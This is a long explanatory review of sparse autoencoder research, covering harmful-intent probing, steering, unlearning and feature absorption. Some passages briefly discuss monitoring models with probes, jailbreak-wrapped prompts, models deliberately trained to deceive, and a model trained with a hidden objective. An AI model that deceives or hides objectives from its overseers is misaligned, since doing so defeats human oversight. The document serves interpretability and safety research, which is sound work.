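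The team didn't think interpretability needed such a list. A rough picture of what a model is computing might be enough to tell whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals. But then researchers need some other way to tell whether SAEs are getting better at what matters. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to serve ambitious goals later, they should already make something possible that was hard without them. It therefore looked for a downstream task, meaning one whose description doesn't mention interpretability, on which to compare SAEs with a well-built simple method.

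The researchers admitted that this kind of evidence is hard to weigh, because a method can fail on a task that suits it badly and a success may be cherry-picked. To limit the problem, they looked for a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and where they thought SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training data. Even if SAEs performed worse than other methods, the task could still be used to test later versions.

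### The prediction

The team expected SAEs to beat probes on unfamiliar data, but not on familiar data, where a probe benefits from labels that SAE training doesn't use. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is an accident of the training examples, and enough data removes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout one dataset but fails elsewhere, while the true signal holds everywhere. More data of the same kind can't separate a spurious correlation from the true signal, because both predict the label equally well until the data changes.

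A dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, can pick up many faint spurious cues. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would represent each concept with one latent or a small cluster of them. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts and could use few spurious cues, so its performance should drop less than a dense probe's when the prompts changed.

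### The prompts and the probes

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would comply.

The team then made both classes harder to recognise. It wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to stop a model from refusing. It also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones by keeping their wording but asking the model only to process the text, for example to count the words. A detector that relies on alarming vocabulary would wrongly flag these.

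This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set had 3,850 examples from other sources: a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, Google DeepMind's own chat data, and a second collection of harmful requests called AdvBench. It also used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewrites not used in training. Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the team preferred weaker ones for training to make the OOD set a harder test.

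All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A probe has to classify the whole prompt, which contains many tokens. Using each latent's highest value across the prompt generally worked best. Using only the values at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request there.

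The team compared the dense probe with the best single latent, with probes that used between 2 and 50 latents, and with a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. To pick the latents, it ranked them by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. It also tried picking them with a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, which gave similar results.

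The first results were disappointing, and the team considered whether the SAEs' training data may have put them at a disadvantage. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the chat model had been trained on its activations on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages, not on conversations. So the team trained new SAEs on chats from scratch, and separately finetuned the old ones (continued their training) on chats. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and the team used the finetuned SAEs from then on because they were quicker to make. Randomly reinitialising some latents before finetuning made no clear difference to the probes, and neither did adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data.

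### What the probes detected

The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, only the 4 and the 5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

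| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss when it reads the *Gemma Scope* SAE's copy | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it reads the finetuned SAE's copy | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Single latents did clearly worse than the dense probe and failed to fit even the training prompts. Finetuning the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap, and in some cases the best single latent then came close to the dense probe.

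Combining several latents solved the problem on familiar prompts. The team reports needing about 20 in its introduction but 5 or more in its results, where it adds that a small gap generally remained. The lower figure may reflect a looser standard of success. With either number, the probes did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds but lost more performance than the dense probe on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

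A probe on the SAE's rebuilt copies can draw on every active latent, so its losses can't come from choosing too few of them. It lost almost nothing on familiar prompts. On the OOD set, its AUROC fell by 0.048 to about 0.95, which raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Finetuning recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

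A weakness of this design is that the dense probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to beat it. In a later test, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and withheld one whole dataset at a time from training. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe scored 0.912 on the withheld data, which left more room for improvement, but a probe on SAE latents scored only 0.838. The two probes read different layers, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because dense probes did about equally well at either layer.

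### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to fire on question marks. The team found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the final comparison.

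They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the prompts by hand. But a parallel study that Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), achieved similar results without an SAE. The researchers ran a linear probe over ordinary text and read the passages on which it fired most strongly.

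The cleaning also complicates the main result, as the authors acknowledge. The dense probe was trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. Without that help, it would presumably have learned the spurious cues and done worse on the OOD set, so a team that had only used probes might not have reached 0.999. This is a reason to use SAEs to inspect a dataset before training a probe on it. Because the flaw is in the data, the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the same model that the probe will monitor.

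### How good linear probes are

The authors were also surprised by how well the dense probe did on what seemed a complex task, and they recommended probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour that uses little compute. Other researchers have since found that such high scores depend heavily on the data.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate Alpaca from one of two sets of malicious questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were more than 99% accurate on familiar data but recognised only 7.5% to 42% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless versions. Rewording them removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had been reacting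 largely to the phrasing of the requests.

These figures aren't directly comparable with an AUROC. Wang and colleagues counted how many prompts fell on the right side of a fixed threshold, and a probe can rank prompts well even if its threshold is badly placed. Google DeepMind's training set also included many harmless prompts with harmful wording, so the probe learned not to rely on wording, and the team had removed the formatting cues. These two features of the data probably account for part of the difference.

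The recommendation led to further work, with Nanda, Conmy and two of their co-authors on the post later working on the probes that Google put into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain only partly solved. Their best setup passes uncertain cases to a language model, which checks fewer than one prompt in ten.

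The probes that SAEs were compared against also continued to improve after March 2025. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, with HarmBench withheld from training, this raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91. Averaged over all the datasets, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

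### Why the SAE probes did worse

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect that several are true at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model, in which case a perfect SAE would also fail this test. The DeepMind team could interpret this in two ways. If well-functioning SAEs don't isolate a concept that people badly want to detect, the method has a basic problem. Or the concept may be vague and depend on the labellers' values, though it is then odd that a linear probe generalised so well.

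The other three explanations concern the particular SAEs. Their latents may represent the relevant concepts too messily for a small set of latents to be useful. Some of the relevant directions may also be missing from the SAE, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. The losses on the rebuilt copies suggest that missing directions were at least part of the problem. Better training might fix both faults.

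Finally, an SAE may represent spurious correlations as cleanly as the true signal. The question-mark latent was easy to interpret, but a good detector should ignore it. Limiting a probe to a few latents doesn't stop it from using such a latent. Fomin later found that between 28% and 44% of the most important latents in SAE probes owed their usefulness to particular datasets. The SAE probes still did worse after the team cleaned the data, which in effect did the same job as reading the latents and deleting the misleading ones, as a researcher could do.

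A reader commented on the post that the model might have its own concept that almost matches what the datasets label as harmful. An SAE that had found the model's concept exactly would then score lower than a probe trained on the human labels, even though the SAE would be the better guide to the model. The reader suggested testing SAEs on predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's behaviour would then determine the right answer. The experiment can't rule out this possibility, since it measured agreement with labels that people had chosen. However, someone who wants to block harmful requests needs a method that agrees with those labels.

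### What the team decided, and on what evidence

The team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It would still use SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour in a model. It planned instead to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and what changes between two versions of a model. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an especially important and workable question about them, or if someone made real progress on their main flaws.

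The researchers stressed that they did not consider SAEs useless and did not want everyone to stop working on them, but they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They thought so much effort had made most sense when SAEs had a good chance of transforming the rest of interpretability, which they now considered unlikely. They applied the same judgement to close relatives of the SAE, such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, and crosscoders, which share one set of latents between layers or models.

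They also advised people who kept working on SAEs to put much less effort into improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, and more into finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents, because this fairly small change had reduced feature absorption. They also saw value in SAEs of acceptable quality that need less compute, since someone who only wants a rough guide to a model has little reason to use the best SAE.

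The post also discusses a problem with JumpReLU SAEs, which tend to have some latents that fire on a large share of all tokens and are hard to interpret. The team had devised a penalty that mostly removed them, but had not tried the resulting SAEs on tasks such as probing or steering. When a reader asked whether the penalty might just split useful directions into pieces, one of the authors agreed that this was plausible and said the team would probably have checked further if it had been continuing with SAEs.

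People have sometimes treated the harmful-intent experiment as the reason for the decision. In a passage quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, for example, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks goes straight from the decision to the experiment. But the authors wrote that their probing results were disheartening and not enough to justify a change of direction on their own. They gave several other reasons:

- Parallel studies had found negative results for SAEs in other kinds of probing, in steering, and in unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.
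- Researchers kept finding flaws in SAEs, including absorption, missing features, and latents that stay silent on text that fits their description.
- The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognising regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text.

The argument rests mainly on the results taken together, because a single failure was weak evidence when nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. The authors thought that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat other methods. They also mention promising work with SAEs on auditing models, unlearning in image generators and forming hypotheses about collections of text. A month later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*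 that probes on around a thousand SAE latents beat ordinary probes on a version of GPT-4o.

### The exchange with Sam Marks

The post set off a discussion on X. Tom McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote that he cared about the goal more than about SAEs, and that methods that work without labels were the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had wanted SAEs to discover unexpected things, but also to represent them crisply and ideally to break activations down completely. He still found discovery promising. The experiment had tested the other two hopes, and he would have expected a crisp and complete breakdown to do better.

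Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that the experiment had tested SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into latents that people understood, he argued, a probe on a few latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. He thought the team had tested a general claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had never found the case for that claim strong. He was glad that someone had run the experiment, but he thought it showed the limits of interpretability rather than of SAEs. He also complained that researchers had shown bad judgement about which tasks interpretability could realistically help with.

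Marks's argument works against the probes on a few latents, and the team came close to conceding it in their own first explanation. The argument is weaker against the probe on the rebuilt copies. If the SAEs had broken the activations down completely, the copies would have been exact and the probe would have performed just as well on them. The drop of 0.048 is therefore direct evidence that these SAEs were incomplete in a way that mattered for the task.

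Nanda replied that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind, and listed the other failures and flaws. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. But he wrote that if people were going to justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs had to be useful for things people cared about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE that came a close second. The clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He thought most good uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus, but leaned towards yes.

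Marks accepted much of this but drew two separate lessons. Poor reconstructions and blurry latents count against SAEs in particular. But when a simple method from outside interpretability wins, he argued, interpretability as a whole is less needed than people thought. His example was a game from his own work in which researchers had to uncover a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model. SAEs had seemed to help, until it turned out that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. He counted linear probes as outside methods too, as long as people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. When a linear probe can find flaws in a dataset just as an SAE can, he thought the credit moved from SAEs to another interpretability technique.

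Conmy, the co-author who joined the exchange, agreed with most of what Marks wrote. He had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, and since the early experiments had moved mostly to other work on model internals and to evaluations. But he still thought SAEs were delivering too little for the effort the field had put into them. On this view, Marks's point was a reason to doubt interpretability more broadly rather than to return to SAEs.

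Marks then described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the latents that a classifier relies on and uses their own understanding to decide which ones it may keep. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender was correlated with profession in its training data, so the classifier had learned to use gender. The researchers found the latents that seemed to be about gender and removed them, without needing any examples that didn't fit this pattern.

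In the comments under the post, he said the discussion had shown him that many people saw SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, the plan to list and check every feature in a model. He agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed. He had only ever treated SAEs as a fancy clustering method that was loosely tied to the model's workings. He estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the rest came from cases like the biographies, where people know what they want a model to ignore but lack the data to train it to do so.

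Another participant doubted that such cases would come up often, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into producing the missing data instead. Marks's own example had also turned out to be easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well too. He said this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems, but he still thought interpretability could help where almost no other technique had a chance.

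## Other comparisons with simpler methods: probing, steering and unlearning

Google DeepMind's experiment tested only one concept, harmful intent, so the poor result for SAEs might have been specific to that task. Three other studies from the months around the team's decision covered a wider range of tasks. One compared probes on 113 datasets, one compared ways of steering a model, and one tested methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. SAEs did not clearly beat simpler methods in any of them, but the margins varied widely, and researchers have since narrowed the gap in steering.

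### Probes on 113 datasets

Like Google DeepMind's team, Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary probes to perform best when clean data was plentiful. They hoped relying on a few meaningful latents would help when the data was poor.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and made them harder in four ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and, for eight datasets, tested the probes on a different kind of text. Most of the probes read Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 *Gemma Scope* latents, picked with the same ranking that Google DeepMind's team used. They compared these with logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers,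 including small neural networks, each tuned over ten settings.

Comparing SAE probes directly with linear probes can mislead, because someone who trains probes on many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test data will sometimes beat a linear probe by luck. The researchers instead asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each dataset, they picked the best simple method on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. The practitioner would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 AUROC on the test data.

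With balanced classes and up to 1,024 clean examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful average gain. Validation data can't reliably show which probe is best when its labels are wrong or the test data is of a different kind, so in those two cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both.

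A latent that works well on one dataset can fail when the data changes. In one test, a single latent recognised English sentences that mention a living room almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. It fired on the English phrase but not on the French one. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, worked in many languages.

Some early results had looked better for SAEs. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They had used each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text, not just its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the simple methods were still reading only the last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the highest value of each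 entry of the activation, which is a poor summary because single entries rarely mean anything. A better rival learns which tokens to read:

score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of (x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The list q scores each token's relevance, the softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and v detects the concept. Adding this probe to the comparison lowered the SAEs' win rate to 8.7%.

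A sparse autoencoder again seemed to have an advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, often on sentences that the dataset labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the original labels in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did much better than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression could also lead them to the labelling errors, which weakened the case that learning without labels had given the autoencoder an advantage.

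The baselines in this study were strong. The researchers ran all the main probes on layer 20 because the simple methods did best there, which if anything put SAEs at a slight disadvantage. Later studies, including Fomin's 2026 test on malicious prompts, have mostly supported the result, but Tillman and Mossing's success with GPT-4o is an exception.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) raises a different objection, that linear probes also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. The triangle of three directions in a plane shows why. Suppose at most two features are active at a time, at any strengths. The activations that contain the first feature then fill a wedge of 240 degrees. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, leaving only 180 degrees on each side, so it can't be right about every combination, though it may be right about all those in its training data.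 In the paper's experiments, SAEs also failed to recover the underlying variables, but sparse coding, the slower method that solves a separate problem for each activation, succeeded. Losing to a linear probe is therefore a reason to doubt SAEs, but it doesn't show that sparse decompositions in general are useless.

### SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs

Better SAEs might have done better on these tests. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. SAEs that did well on that trade-off did not reliably do well on the other measures.

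The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda had introduced in December 2024. It has nested groups of latents, and each group has to rebuild the activation by itself. With groups of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 latents, for example, the loss would be

loss = ‖x − x′_1000‖² + ‖x − x′_4000‖² + ‖x − x′_16000‖²

where x′_1000 is the copy made from the first 1,000 latents alone. This discourages absorption, in which a latent for pigs, say, lets the "mammal" latent stay off. The smallest group may have no latent for pigs, so it needs the "mammal" latent to fire on them.

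Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs but scored best on five of the eight measures. They had the least absorption and the best probes on single latents. They also did best on a test of whether changing a few latents can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the city's language as French. As the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption got worse in the other designs but barely changed in Matryoshka SAEs.

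The other two measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led have proved unreliable. One turns Marks's biographies example into a score by measuring how much of the classifier's bias disappears when a few gender-related latents are switched off. The other switches off the latents tied to one class and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored SAEs at successive stages of training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The most reliable measure in the audit was probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, though it too was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

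*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues note that methods without SAEs beat them on several of its tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured that gap on their synthetic activations using F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The best SAE design, again a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression reached 0.974. The regression had the advantage of more than a million labelled activations. But the labels were the true features, so the gap can't come from a mismatch between human labels and a model's own concepts, which a reader had suggested as an explanation in the case of harmful intent.

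### Steering and AxBench

Golden Gate Claude had made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a concept into a model's answers, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took its concepts, 500 for each of four layers, from Neuronpedia's descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Methods that learn from examples used 144 short texts per concept, half with the concept and half without, all written by language models.

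To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concept in texts, some of which used related words in a different sense.

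| Method | Labelled examples needed | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations | yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | no | 0.695 | 0.165 |
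| SAE latent chosen with the labels | yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the SAEs' poor result in detection came from choosing latents by their Neuronpedia descriptions. When the researchers used labelled texts to find the best latent instead, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Detection was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing latents with the labels did not improve steering, however.

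Prompting is a very strong baseline for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison if the goal is only to make the model talk about a topic such as bridges. Steering with the difference between average activations is a more informative comparison for testing whether a latent does what its description says. The SAEs came closer to matching this method, which beat them on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. The SAEs also steered better than linear probes did.

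*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. People usually name a latent after the text that activates it, but that text may not match the latent's effect on the model's output. One latent in an early layer activated on the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school" over and over. Turning up another, in a late layer, produced fluent sentences about hair.

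To find latents useful for steering, Arad and colleagues computed which words each latent's decoder direction should make more likely. They then turned the latent up on the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether those words became more likely. This takes a single run of the model and no labelled texts. Latents that strongly promoted their predicted words seldom fired on those same words, so the usual practice of naming latents by the text they fire on is a poor guide to steering.

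| Steering scores for Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in Wu and colleagues' test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in Arad and colleagues' rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in Arad and colleagues' rerun, best latents only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement. But part of it appeared when they reran the test, before they removed any latents, perhaps because they drew different instructions or the judge was inconsistent. At layer 31, selecting latents raised the score by only about a fifth. They also copied the other methods' scores from *AxBench*, which covered all the concepts, including those without a good latent.

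In a further reply from May 2026, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAE steering closer to the performance of finetuning. They named latents using tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by how often each latent fired on the tagged posts, kept the 50 best pairs per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the SAEs did about as well as LoRA had done in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. This comparison favours SAEs because the researchers picked the concepts to fit the latents. The new concepts also seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the *AxBench* concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products.

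Researchers were still working on how to choose latents in late 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice, and that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe often steer about equally well. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), regression coefficients that might be used to pick latents had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, so a latent that seemed to favour an answer could make it less likely. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes many current methods as selecting and weighting latents using contrasting sets of examples, much as contrastive activation addition does without an SAE. These methods may steer better, but they lose the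 advantage of not needing examples.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers may want a model to forget something dangerous without losing anything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma chat models, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. To rule out lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options. They then looked for latents that fired often on specialised biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia.

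Switching off a relevant latent had no visible effect. In one case, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability when the researchers held the latent at zero. When they set it to about −20 wherever it would have fired, the model chose a wrong answer with the same confidence. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, so this looks more like steering the model away from the answer than making it forget.

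Farrell and colleagues compared the SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous material and preserve them elsewhere. Both methods could lower the model's score on the hazardous questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text. On the web-text measure, the SAE method worked better with ten latents than with 20 or 50. They concluded that the SAE method could not compete unless either the SAEs or the way of using them changed a great deal.

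RMU was a strong baseline on test scores, but it may not remove knowledge either. Farrell and colleagues cite work that recovered much of the lost knowledge by deleting one direction from the activations of a model treated with RMU. They also tested whether their own method depended on the meaning of the latents, by inserting a random direction whenever a biology latent fired. This worked much less well on one model but just as well on the other, where the SAE may have served only to detect when to disrupt the activations.

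The SAE method changes activations and leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. That might be enough for a company that offers its model only through its own servers, but not for one that publishes the weights.

Several later papers have tried to improve on this. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more favourable to setting latents to fixed values. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastively trained SAEs, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines the number of latents, which Farrell and colleagues had suggested investigating. Researchers are still working on unlearning with SAEs, and they agree less about its prospects than about those of probing.

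### Finding concepts that nobody has named

SAEs have had more success at suggesting hypotheses about large collections of text, for example about what makes people click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a three-step procedure by Rajiv Movva and colleagues. First, an SAE turns each headline into a short list of active latents. SAEs trained on headlines include latents for "how to" questions, direct requests and economic inequality. Next, a regression picks the few latents that best predict clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines that activate each of those latents with headlines that don't, and writes down the difference. The 2026 paper adds a way to account for factors the researcher already knows about.

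Economists and other social scientists have begun to use SAEs to propose hypotheses about collections of text, according to *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025). Language models are a strong alternative, because they can read a sample of the texts and propose hypotheses themselves. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with language models and with ordinary embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, on tasks such as finding differences between datasets. The researchers first checked each use on datasets with known answers, which makes this a more demanding test than the early comparisons with single neurons.

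In *Position*, Movva and others argue that work such as finding which concepts predict clicks differs from probing, steering and unlearning in what the researcher knows at the start. Kantamneni and colleagues had labels for every concept, Wu and colleagues had a description of each one, and Farrell and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove. The simpler methods could use that knowledge. A researcher looking for concepts that predict clicks can't label examples of them in advance, because even if a concept is familiar, such as surprise, the researcher doesn't yet know that it predicts clicks.

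The distinction explains why SAEs can do worse in all three comparisons and still be useful, but the failures also matter for discovery. Someone browsing latents could read the English examples for the living-room latent and conclude that it stood for the concept in general, when it took a labelled test in French to show that it didn't.

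## Tests of whether the latents reflect what the model learned

Researchers test separately whether an SAE's latents match anything the language model has learned, because how well the SAE performs on a task, even compared with a linear probe, doesn't establish this. They train SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose, compare trained SAEs with random controls, and train the same SAE several times to see whether it finds the same latents.

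### Feature absorption

Some features of real text have a clear right answer, such as whether a word starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of single words and searched *Gemma Scope* for latents that track each letter. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S.

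A second latent, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, supplied the missing information, an effect the researchers call feature absorption. Its direction overlaps with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off this second latent harmed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

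Absorption comes from the pressure to be sparse. Suppose that s and t are directions of length one, at right angles, for "starts with S" and for the word "short". Because the word always starts with S, its activation is s + t. An SAE with two latents could represent it in either of these ways:

| | Directions of the two latents | Values on "short" | Active latents | Sum of values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
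| Separate features | s and t | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorption | s and (s + t)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, and both use only the S latent for other words that start with S. Absorption has a lower penalty whether training penalises the sum of the latents' values or the number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only with another. They also trained a small SAE on four made-up features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one depended on another.

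They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Matryoshka SAEs have since reduced it. Absorption matters for monitoring because a latent that seems to track deception could fail to fire on some kinds of deception that have latents of their own. Reading the passages on which it does fire would not reveal these misses.

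*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a related fault called sharding, in which several latents share one direction but fire in different contexts. One latent for colour might fire only near gendered language, and another only in certain grammatical positions. In one pair, one latent fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. An SAE with sharding can have normal reconstruction error and sparsity while representing far fewer distinct concepts than it has latents.

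### 3,200 known directions

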